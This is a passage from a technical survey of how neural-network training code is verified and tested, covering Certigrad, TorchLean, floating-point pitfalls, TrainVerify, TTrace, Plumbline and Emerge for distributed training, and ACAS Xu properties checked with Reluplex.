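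The equation doesn't hold for every graph, so the full theorem has four preconditions. The graph must be well formed, which includes giving every node a unique name. Certain nodes must be differentiable whatever the random draws. The integrals behind the averages must exist, and moving the derivative inside them must be valid. Selsam and colleagues discovered these conditions while working on the proof, which couldn't be completed without them. They then wrote a program that proves the conditions for a particular model, since the theorem about `bprop` doesn't apply to a model that violates them.

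Selsam and colleagues built `bprop` in two stages. The first version was deliberately simple and handled one parameter at a time, recomputing everything. It began as a placeholder that returned zero, and the unfinished proof showed what each branch had to return. The second version handled all the parameters together and stored intermediate results. They proved it equal to the first, which became a reference implementation, a simpler version of a computation that serves as the specification for another version. The faster code was short, but the proof exposed two mistakes in it, one conceptual and one syntactic.

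### What the trained autoencoder depended on

Selsam and colleagues tested Certigrad by training an autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The encoder and decoder had two layers each. They trained the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, using the same optimisation method and running both systems on two processor cores. The losses fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took only 7 per cent longer for each pass through the training data. The proofs add no running time because Lean checks them during development.

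The trusted base was larger than the word "bug-free" in the paper's title suggests. Apart from Lean's proof checker, it included:

- **The assumed mathematics.** Certigrad's authors took real numbers, integrals and derivative rules as axioms instead of constructing them. One false axiom is enough to ruin everything. The harmless-looking rule $x/x = 1$, without the condition $x \neq 0$, gives $0 = 0 \cdot 1 = 0 \cdot (0/0) = (0 \cdot 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1$. The first draft left out conditions on integrals on purpose, and the authors put them back later. This added two of the theorem's four preconditions but didn't change the program.
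- **The random samplers.** The proof assumes that the Gaussian sampler really draws from a Gaussian.
- **Eigen**, an optimised library for matrix arithmetic, and the C++ code that connects it to Lean. The proof covers simpler matrix operations, and nobody proved that Eigen's are equivalent.
- **Real numbers in place of floating-point numbers.** The theorem is about exact numbers, and the program computes with rounded ones.

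So the program that ran almost as fast as TensorFlow isn't quite the program in the theorem. The proof rules out the errors it targeted, wrong algebra and faulty bookkeeping, but not a bug in Eigen. Building a mathematical library from first principles removes the risk of false axioms, and Lean's community has since done this in Mathlib. Shahin's certificates rest on Mathlib, and each depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

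### TorchLean: one graph for several jobs

A proof can also fail to apply because it is about a different model from the one that runs. Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to a file in a format such as ONNX, which a separate tool then analyses. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some exporters record only the operations of one run. Suppose the car detector's code brightens an image if it is too dark. If an engineer exports the model using a daytime photograph, the file may omit the brightening step. Any proof about the file would then be about a detector that never brightens images. Different versions of a format can also define the same operation differently.

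TorchLean, a framework for writing neural networks in Lean, addresses this mismatch with a single computation graph. Each node is labeled with an operation, such as matrix multiplication, and each operation has one mathematical definition. The code that runs the network, the code that differentiates it and the tools that prove bounds on its outputs all use this graph. George and colleagues proved that translating a program into the graph preserves its result for every input, but only for a restricted class of programs. Guarantees about a model imported from PyTorch or ONNX also depend on the import being correct. The graph can't contain a branch that depends on the data. When a program has such a branch, a theorem links each completed run to a graph with the same values and gradients, but that graph describes only the branch taken.

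In TorchLean, the shape of each array is part of its type. A 64 by 10 matrix has a different type from a 10 by 64 matrix, so if a program confuses them, Lean rejects it before it runs. The same rule prevents an optimiser from pairing a weight matrix with a gradient of a different shape. Shape errors are among the most common bugs in machine-learning code, and they don't always cause a crash. Suppose a network produces scores for 3 images and 3 classes, and a programmer wants to add one number per class. Adding one number per image also gives a 3 by 3 table, so a conventional framework can add the numbers along the wrong axis without raising an error. Types that record only lengths don't prevent this mistake, because both axes have length 3, but TorchLean also requires the programmer to specify how a small array is stretched to fit a large one.

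### Backpropagation as a theorem

Backpropagation is the usual way of computing gradients. It runs through the graph from the output back to the inputs and applies the chain rule at each node. George and colleagues prove that for a graph $G$, an input $x$ and a list of numbers $\bar{y}$ with one entry for each output,

$$\mathrm{backprop}(G, x, \bar{y}) = \big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top}\, \bar{y}.$$

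Here $[\![G]\!]$ is the mathematical function that the graph computes, and $D[\![G]\!](x)$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives at $x$, with one row per output and one column per input. The symbol $\top$ swaps rows and columns. The entries of $\bar{y}$ weight the outputs. When the only output is a loss, $\bar{y}$ is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient. The inputs include the model's weights, so the equation covers the gradients used in training.

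A small graph shows what the proof has to establish. Let one node compute $a = x^2$, another compute $b = 3x$, and the last compute $y = a + b$. At $x = 2$, the backward pass starts with 1 at $y$ and sends 1 to both $a$ and $b$. Node $a$ contributes $2x = 4$ to the gradient at $x$, node $b$ contributes 3, and the program adds them to get 7, which is correct because the derivative is $2x + 3$. If the program overwrote the first contribution with the second, it would return 3. The general proof adds one node at a time, showing that if backpropagation is correct for the graph so far and the new node's own rule is correct, then backpropagation is correct for the larger graph.

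The theorem has three hypotheses. The graph must be well typed, the numbers must be real numbers, and every operation must have a correct derivative rule. George and colleagues proved the last of these separately for many operations:

| Coverage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Proof for every input | matrix multiplication, convolution, tanh, softplus, softmax, common losses |
| Proof under a condition | ReLU away from 0, logarithm of positive numbers, maximum without ties |
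| Proof for some larger blocks | attention without a mask, dropout with a fixed mask |
| No proof | complete GPT-style networks, masked decoder blocks, pooling, GPU code |

The theorem covers ReLU, the operation $\max(0, x)$, only when its input is not zero. The slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so ReLU has no derivative at zero, though the program still returns a fixed answer there. Exact zeros occur in practice. If a convolution has zero biases, as many do at the start of training, an all-black patch of an image gives the next ReLU an input of exactly 0. Many image networks also use pooling, which merges neighbouring values and has no proof, so an ordinary car detector could easily fall outside the theorem.

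### Declared boundaries around GPU code

Large networks need graphics processors (GPUs), and the code for those is outside Lean. TorchLean attaches each GPU routine to an operation whose definition is already in the graph, and records the assumption that the routine's output agrees with that definition. The assumption lists what agreement depends on, including the shape and memory layout of the arrays, the rounding mode and the order of additions. George and colleagues test some of these assumptions but prove none. Their theorem about FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a transformer's attention step, equates two mathematical definitions. The settings that control the fast version's schedule have no effect on either definition, so the theorem doesn't verify any GPU program.

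People ordinarily trust a framework's differentiation code, table of derivative rules, compiler and native kernels, according to *Autograd Proofs*, a chapter of TorchLean's documentation. TorchLean removes the need to trust the differentiation code. How much of the rest must still be trusted depends on where the program runs. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, a later description of TorchLean, explains that the backward pass is always Lean code, but on a GPU, PyTorch's underlying library computes the values and the local gradients. That library is unverified, and the theorem assumes that its local gradients are right. The Lean code combines them correctly, but training across many devices adds further ways to combine them wrongly.

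Doing the arithmetic inside Lean is possible but slow. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a small neural controller first in Python and then in TorchLean, which simulated every 32-bit operation bit by bit. Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long. Certigrad's 7 per cent was possible because it used Eigen for the arithmetic, and Eigen's correctness was assumed rather than proved.

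### How rounding can undo a proof

Both gradient theorems are about real numbers. The function $\mathrm{softsign}(x) = x/(1 + |x|)$ shows what can happen when a computer rounds. Over the real numbers its derivative is $1/(1+|x|)^2$, which is always positive, so a larger input always gives a larger output. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which this fails in 32-bit arithmetic. The smaller is 15, and the computer gets its output exactly right: $15/16 = 0.9375$. The larger is about 15.00000286:

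| Step | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 15.00000286 | 15.00000286 |
| $1 + x$ | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 |
| $x/(1+x)$ | 0.93750001 | 0.93749994 |

The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. The sum falls halfway between two of them and rounds up, which makes the denominator slightly too large, so the output drops below 0.9375. A proof that softsign never decreases is correct, but the output of the program that computes it can still decrease. A correct gradient does not prevent this, because it is positive at both points.

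The error there is in the eighth decimal place, but rounding can also make a result unusable. The correct softplus gradient from the Certigrad example is $e^x/(1+e^x)$, which is almost exactly 1 at $x = 100$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{100}$ is too large to store, so the computer replaces it with infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The formula $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ returns 1 for the same input. Lean can prove the two formulas equal over the real numbers, but that proof can't be used to tell which one works in 32-bit arithmetic.

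Such errors can matter in whole networks. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard (2020), who used numerical error to refute robustness claims. The order of operations is one source of this error. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ is 0, whereas $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ is 1, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX files don't contain enough detail to settle such questions, so an analyst who has only the exported file can't know exactly which function the deployed program computes.

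One response is to verify the program's actual code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 small verification problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight leading software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems and an incorrect one on 3 per cent. The incorrect verdicts are more worrying, because they make up about a fifth of all verdicts given. The tools had improved a lot after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, but they still couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

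TorchLean instead makes the choice of arithmetic part of each theorem. It includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, written in Lean, and a simpler model that computes each step exactly and then rounds. George and colleagues prove that the two agree for the basic operations as long as no result overflows or becomes "not a number". They can then add up the rounding errors across a network to bound how far the network can be from its real-valued version. They still have to assume that a particular chip behaves like the model. The arithmetic standard doesn't prescribe the results of functions such as the exponential, so two compliant machines may differ.

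### The right gradient of the wrong loss

Certigrad's theorem holds for every graph that meets its preconditions, and TorchLean's holds for every graph built from operations with correct rules. Neither theorem depends on whether the loss is sensible. If an engineer reverses the sign of the car detector's loss, verified gradient code will still compute the gradient of that loss correctly, but training will make the detector worse at finding cars. The same applies if the labels are wrong, because the labels are part of the loss.

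Exact gradients don't guarantee that training converges. For example, the loss $w^2$ has gradient $2w$. With a step size of 1.1, each update replaces $w$ with $w - 1.1 \times 2w = -1.2w$. A weight that starts at 1 goes to $-1.2$, then 1.44, then $-1.728$, moving further from the minimum at every step. With the same gradient code and a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks the weight by a fifth.

The theorems also don't cover how the model will perform on new images. A detector that has memorised its training set can have zero loss and a correct gradient of zero, yet still fail on images from a new street. Bounds on that kind of failure are separate theorems, which researchers have begun to formalise. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) cites a Lean proof of one such bound by Sonoda and colleagues. These bounds usually assume that the new images come from the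 same distribution as the training images, but nobody can define that distribution for a car on public roads.

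## Large training runs: TrainVerify and Plumbline

A large language model doesn't fit on one GPU, so correct gradient code for one machine is not enough to train it. Engineers divide the model among hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which takes a lot of extra code to split up the numbers, move them between machines and put them back together. The single-device version of the model, which engineers already have, is a good specification for this code because it is a much simpler program for the same computation.

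Certigrad's authors used the same idea on a small scale when they proved fast gradient code equal to a slow version. Let $f$ be the simple version and $g$ the complicated one. The requirement is

$$\forall x.\ g(x) = f(x).$$

Like the specification for gradients, this specification doesn't require a definition of the model's task. But to satisfy it, $g$ must reproduce any mistake in $f$.

### Silent errors in distributed training

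Engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. With data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups then combine their gradients. With tensor parallelism, different GPUs hold pieces of the same matrix. With pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds different layers and passes its results to the next group. One plan for Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, uses 64-way data, 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, which requires $64 \times 8 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ GPUs.

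Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, went through the commit logs and issue reports of three training frameworks and counted the bugs that came from dividing the work:

| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong splitting of data or operations | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong scheduling | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Bugs in total | 26 | 28 | 25 |

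Some bugs have more than one cause, so the totals are smaller than the sums. The counts include only bugs that somebody noticed, and many bugs of this kind neither crash the program nor stop the loss from falling. In Megatron-LM, a wrong scaling factor for the loss went unnoticed for more than eight months. Lu and colleagues report that people trained many models with the bug in that time, and that diagnosing it took more than ten days of combined effort.

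Watching the loss is a slow way to find such errors. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared a correct training run with one that had a known silent bug. The loss curves took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3 per cent.

### A product split over two GPUs

Suppose one step of a model multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4). A single device computes $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 11$. With tensor parallelism, GPU 0 holds the 1 and the 3 and computes 3, while GPU 1 holds the 2 and the 4 and computes 8. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, a communication operation that adds the values from all the GPUs in a group and gives each of them the total, so both continue with 11.

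TrainVerify, the tool that Lu and colleagues built, checks every intermediate result as well as the final one. Let $t$ be an array of numbers, or tensor, in the single-device model, and let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be its counterparts on the GPUs. The plan for the GPUs is parallelization equivalent to the model if, for every such $t$ and every input $x$,

$$t(x) = t_1(x) \oplus \dots \oplus t_n(x).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the way the plan distributes that tensor. It can mean that the pieces add up to $t$, that they give $t$ when joined end to end, or that each one is a full copy of $t$. In the example, the counterparts must add up to 11 before the all-reduce, and each must equal 11 afterwards:

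| What the GPUs do | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | Is each a copy of 11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One all-reduce | 11 | 11 | yes |
| No all-reduce | 3 | 8 | no |
| Two all-reduces | 22 | 22 | no |

Running the all-reduce over the wrong group of GPUs can also break the equality. Suppose GPUs 2 and 3 are processing another example and have partial results of 1 and 4. If the all-reduce sums across all four GPUs instead of within each pair, every GPU gets 16. None of these faults necessarily stops the program, because the next layer can compute with 3, 16 or 22 as well as with 11.

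### From four numbers to 405 billion parameters

A proof has to cover every input, so TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols. If the row is $(a_1, a_2)$ and the column is $(b_1, b_2)$, the single-device result is $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$. Without the all-reduce, GPU 0 continues with $a_1b_1$. TrainVerify uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas about arithmetic, to check whether the two expressions are always equal. They are not, and Z3 can return a counterexample, such as setting all four symbols to 1, which gives 2 on the single device and 1 on GPU 0.

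Symbols also avoid rounding errors, which can make correct programs give different results. Lu and colleagues multiplied two matrices on a GPU, then multiplied only the first row of the first matrix by the second. The result should have been identical to the first row of the full product, but the largest difference was 1,669.25. A test that requires equal numbers would raise a false alarm. The symbols stand for exact real numbers, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

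TrainVerify starts from two graphs of operations, one for a single device and one for all the GPUs. PyTorch's tracing records only the forward pass, from input to output, so the tool adds the backward pass, the optimiser's update and measurements such as the size of the gradient. TrainVerify also needs each tensor's lineage, a record of how its pieces on the GPUs correspond to the original. The lineage determines what $\oplus$ means at each point.

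The formula for a whole language model would be far too long for any solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages at tensors with a known lineage. For each stage, the solver assumes that the inputs correspond and must prove that the outputs do too. If stage $f_1$ equals its distributed version $g_1$ for all inputs, and $f_2$ equals $g_2$, then $f_2(f_1(x)) = g_2(g_1(x))$ for all $x$. The plan passes if every stage does, and if one fails, the engineers know which stage to inspect. Each proof only assumes the previous stage's result, so the solver can work on many stages at once. On a plan for eight GPUs, checking stages in parallel cut the time from over 90 seconds to under 18.

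Even one stage can be too large to give every matrix entry its own symbol. Multiplying a 256 by 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix involves about 1.6 million entries, counting the result. But every entry of the result comes from the same formula, applied to a different row and column, so TrainVerify shrinks the matrices and keeps the operations. Each entry of the result must still be a sum of at least two products, because with only one there would be no addition, and TrainVerify would miss a mistake in that step.

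A written proof justifies the shrinking. It covers operations that use the same formula for every output entry and read input positions that change at a constant rate as the output position changes. Because the rate is constant, the positions used for output entries 0 and 1 along each dimension determine the positions used for all the others. If the two programs agree on these few entries for every input, they agree on the full-sized matrices. A separate argument by induction covers sums and similar reductions. Lu and colleagues had to individually handle operations that fit neither pattern, such as looking up a word's vector in a table.

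As a result, longer texts and wider layers hardly affect the verification time. It grows with the number of layers and the number of pieces into which the plan divides the work. The six largest verifications ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
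| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

Nine hours is short compared with a training run of two or three months, and the verification can run during training. The framework nnScaler generated the plans, and the one for DeepSeek-V3 671B only approximates DeepSeek's own arrangement, so the proofs do not cover the runs in which Meta and DeepSeek trained their models.

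### What TrainVerify catches and what people must trust

Lu and colleagues sort distributed-training bugs into seven classes. A proof of equivalence rules out four of them: wrong communication operations, wrong groups of GPUs, wrong splitting of an operation, and wrong scaling of losses or gradients. It also rules out pipeline schedules that change the result, but it doesn't check whether a schedule is efficient. The proof doesn't cover the other two classes, because they concern how a program updates and lays out its local memory buffers.

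To test this, they chose 14 real bugs from the three frameworks and recreated them in nnScaler. TrainVerify detected all 14, each in under a minute. Two broke the order of dependencies, two gave tensors of the wrong shape, and the other ten failed the proof of equality. The tool also found new faults in nnScaler. Some plans in its example code split a text among several GPUs but didn't split the table that encodes word positions, so a GPU with a later part of the text encoded its words as if the text began there.

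The 14 bugs are evidence about kinds of mistakes, but Lu and colleagues couldn't run TrainVerify on Megatron-LM itself. TrainVerify requires a graph with lineage, and Megatron-LM divides the work using ordinary code, so somebody would first have to extract a graph from that code.

The proof does not cover the programs that carry out the plan. GPU kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, belong to the trusted base, and so do the communication libraries. In the proof, an all-reduce is simply a sum, so a bug in the library that performs it would make the training wrong even though the plan is correct. The trusted base also includes the program that extracts the graphs and the symbolic versions of the operations, which people wrote by hand (one batch of 40 took 32 hours and 500 lines of code). Because nnScaler produces both the single-device plan and the distributed one, an operation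 it failed to record could be missing from both without causing a mismatch. Errors in the lineage are less dangerous because, according to Lu and colleagues, they can cause a false alarm but never a false pass.

TrainVerify's proof uses real numbers, but GPUs round theirs, which leaves another gap between the proof and the actual training run. Engineers sometimes widen this gap on purpose to reduce communication between machines. For example, a distributed version of a model like DeepSeek-V3 often restricts which machines can process a given word, so it is not strictly equal to the single-device model. The user can tell TrainVerify to replace such a shortcut with the exact computation, but the proof then doesn't cover the shortcut that the GPUs use.

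### Testing the program that runs

TTrace, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, runs a distributed training program and a reference version for one training step with identical weights and data, then compares their intermediate tensors. The reference is usually a smaller version of the model that fits on one device. Jiang and colleagues considered proving the two versions equivalent, but judged that complex distributed programs with custom GPU code are infeasible to trace into formulas, and that solving nonlinear formulas over the real numbers can take too much computation.

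To set the comparison's tolerance for rounding, TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much rounding alone can change each tensor. If the distributed version differs by more, the tool reports a possible bug. One early mistake can make all the later tensors wrong, so TTrace can also overwrite the input of each part of the network with the same values in both versions. Any part whose output still differs then contains a bug of its own.

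TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, and connecting it to Megatron-LM took fewer than ten lines of code. Its test includes the real kernels and real rounding, which TrainVerify leaves out. But it covers only one input and usually a small model, and Lu and colleagues warn that small tests can miss bugs that appear only at full scale.

### Plumbline: a specification for each part of a run

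A training run also reads data, loads a model, saves its progress and exports the result, and many silent errors occur in these steps. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that tests a model before training. The tool could not catch 15 of 18 silent errors from a public collection, because they were in places such as the training loop, the data loader or the distributed code.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check all these parts. It runs tests and proves nothing, but for each part it states what correct training means, what to compare with and how close the match must be:

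| Part of the run | Correct training means | Reference | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions | The job runs the versions that the framework declares | The framework's declarations | Exact |
| Communication | Each operation gives its defined result on every GPU | A formula | Exact |
| Data | The model sees each conversation as it will in use, and the loss covers the text it generates | Official chat template and tokenizer | Exact on every row |
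| Building and loading | The model in memory is the released model | Official configuration and weights | Exact |
| Saving and resuming | A resumed run continues from its saved state | The state at the save | Bit for bit |
| Export and serving | The exported model is the trained model and serves as the original does | The original weights on the same server software | Bit for bit at learning rate 0, and equal server behaviour |
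| Loss and optimiser | The loss is the average over the right tokens, and updates follow the recipe | Recomputation at higher precision | Exact or within rounding |
| One training step | Loss and gradients match under each supported setting | The model's own released code | Within 4 times the measured noise |
| Whole run | The run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end | The published recipe | The run's records show both |

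A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A chat template adds markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.

Some of the exact checks use simple tricks. Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with "not a number", so any weight the loading code skips is easy to see. To test an export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. The weights shouldn't change, so the exported file must match the original bit for bit. When a check's tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also inserts that fault into a copy of the data and makes sure the check catches it.

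For a single training step, the framework computes a gradient $g$ on GPUs, and the model's released code computes $g_{\text{ref}}$ on an ordinary processor with higher precision. The comparison uses only the first layers of the model, chosen to include every type of layer. For each component, such as attention, Plumbline calculates the relative error

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert},$$

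where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a list of numbers regarded as a vector. It also measures two kinds of noise: the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and the difference between low-precision and high-precision runs of the reference. The component fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger one. With noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, for example, it fails above 2 per cent.

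Wen and colleagues examined these results for three models. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise where they knew of no defect, and at least 4.35 times where a step had a known defect and failed. This supports the claim that the bound of 4 causes few false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that the bound catches most defects, because the 4.35 figure comes only from steps that had already failed.

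Plumbline's rule for whole runs is far looser. Plumbline runs the published recipe on a small dataset and also trains for 100 steps on each of three kinds of text. A run passes if its records show that it followed the recipe and stayed stable. Plumbline also records a comparison with an accepted earlier run but doesn't yet use it to pass or fail runs.

Coding agents operate Plumbline, so it matters who controls the specification. An agent plans and runs the checks and looks for the cause of each failure, but it can't change the pass/fail rules within a version of the system. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it.

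### Sixty-one problems, 32 of them silent

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five newly released models on three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent.

In one case, a framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with one matrix transposed in each of 32 experts (sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens). The matrices are square, so transposing them didn't change their shape, and types that record array shapes, like TorchLean's, couldn't have caught the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the whole-run check.

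Another problem was a larger-scale version of the double all-reduce from the two-GPU example. Some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient because eight GPUs summed a gradient they had already summed. A proof of parallelization equivalence is designed to rule out this kind of error.

A proof that assumes real arithmetic could not have ruled out a third problem, which came from rounding. A run stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to such a weight rounds back to the old value. Of the sampled weights that would have changed in a step under real arithmetic, 92 per cent kept their value.

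Data errors were the most common silent errors. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the framework left out the end-of-reply token when computing the loss, so the training didn't teach the model to stop. The graph of operations is correct in such a case, but comparing with the official template reveals the error before any GPU starts.

The checks differed greatly in which problems they found first:

| Found first by | Problems | Silent ones |
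|---|---|---|
| Checks on data, loading, saving, export and optimiser | 26 | 23 |
| Check on one training step | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Whole runs | 21 | 1 |

This pattern is partly due to the order of work, since checks that run before training can catch problems first. But at least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run check, so that check would have missed them in any order. The whole runs were useful for finding other failures, such as crashes, hangs and running out of memory. The number of problems missed by every check is unknown.

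### Why the rules get weaker

The rules are strictest where a correct result already exists as a file or a formula and the program only has to reproduce it. When a program loads a model, the correct weights are the ones in the released file. One training step also has a right answer in real arithmetic, but two correct programs round differently, so the rule needs a tolerance and can miss errors smaller than that tolerance.

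Over a whole run, the differences between correct programs build up. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that identical training runs with the same random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. Even if a company could afford to train a large model twice, comparing the two runs would require a wide tolerance. A new model usually has no earlier run to compare with. The remaining requirement is that training be stable, and the model with the transposed matrices met it.

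Neither matching gradients nor Certigrad's theorem shows that the loss was well chosen. Stability and recipe compliance don't show this either, because they describe how the training went rather than what the finished model can do.

### When the reference is wrong

Only some references can be wrong. The official chat template defines a model's conversation format, so a framework that departs from it is wrong by definition. But the released code for a layer is someone's attempt to implement the intended mathematics, and it can have bugs.

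Tools that compare programs usually assume that the simpler one is right. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), for instance, compares a single-device graph with a distributed one and treats the single-device graph as more trustworthy because it has fewer transformations. The method uses rewrite rules to find equal expressions and groups them into classes. If the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same class, the graphs are equivalent. Operations that never join a shared class may indicate an error.

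Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, extended this method to programs from different frameworks. They compared models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common reference, with the same models in vLLM, which runs them faster. Two correct implementations of the same model can differ. In GPT-2, for example, vLLM stores a weight matrix with rows and columns swapped, and the two libraries use different operations for the same calculation.

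Nobody can write rewriting rules for all such differences in advance, so Emerge finds rules as it goes. It runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate results with matching values. It proposes a general rule from each match and tries to prove the rule with a solver. If a rule involves a GPU routine that the solver can't analyse, Emerge tests it on random inputs instead. On five models it used 86 rules; it proved 64 and only tested the other 22. A verdict of "equivalent" therefore rests partly on testing, and it covers only the program paths that the chosen inputs exercised.

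Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones, including one in Transformers. GPT-2 has a setting that controls the scaling of its attention scores, but the setting had no effect with one of the library's faster attention routines. If an engineer had used that configuration as the reference, a correct program would have failed the comparison, and a program with the same fault would have passed. Emerge could find the bug because the scaling was missing from only one of the two programs it compared. A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but a person still has to decide which.

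For this reason, Plumbline never uses a reference produced by the code under test. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all its settings share the same new code for that model. Comparing two settings can't reveal a fault they share. The model's released code is more independent, but some frameworks run that code as part of their own, in which case the one-step check can't detect a bug in it.

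A new model may also have no suitable reference yet. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Transformers version when Wen and colleagues tested it, so Plumbline returned no verdict on its layers. DeepSeek's own inference code could serve as a reference for the forward pass only, since it has no gradients to compare.

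## Aircraft collision avoidance: a learned function with physical inputs

Training code can pass every check and still produce a model that behaves badly, so engineers also need requirements on the learned function itself. These are easiest to write when the function's inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards us" as a few inequalities on the inputs. Nobody can write a similar set of inequalities on pixel values to express "this image contains a car".

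### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list its seven inputs:

| Symbol | Input | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance to the intruder | feet |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| $\psi$ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | radians |
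| $v_{\text{own}}$ | The aircraft's own speed | feet per second |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | The intruder's speed | feet per second |
| $\tau$ | Time until the two lose vertical separation | seconds |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | Previous advisory | one of five |

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives each advisory a score and selects the one with the lowest score.

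ACAS Xu originally used a large table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. Engineers compute the logic for this family of systems by optimisation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to replace it. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

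Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so no number of tests can rule out bad advice between the tested points.

### Two properties in words and in symbols

Katz and colleagues stated ten properties. Property 3 is that when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Writing $y_C$ for the score of that advisory and $y_{WL}, y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}$ for the scores of the four turns, the property is that for all inputs

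$$\begin{aligned}&1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \ \wedge\ |\theta| \le 0.06 \ \wedge\ \psi \ge 3.10 \ \wedge\ v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \ \wedge\ v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\\ &\Rightarrow\ y_C > \min(y_{WL}, y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}).\end{aligned}$$

An angle $\theta$ of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a $\psi$ close to $\pi$ means the two aircraft fly in nearly opposite directions.

Property 8 applies to the single network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a $\tau$ of 100 seconds. If the intruder is behind the aircraft and flying roughly the same way, the network must either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict":

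$$\begin{aligned}&0 \le \rho \le 60760 \ \wedge\ -\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi \ \wedge\ |\psi| \le 0.1 \ \wedge\ 600 \le v_{\text{own}}, v_{\text{int}} \le 1200\\ &\Rightarrow\ \min(y_C, y_{WL}) \le \min(y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}).\end{aligned}$$

### How Reluplex looks for a counterexample

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that violates the property. It checks whether any values satisfy the precondition, the network's equations and the negation of the postcondition all at once. If none do, the property holds for every input.

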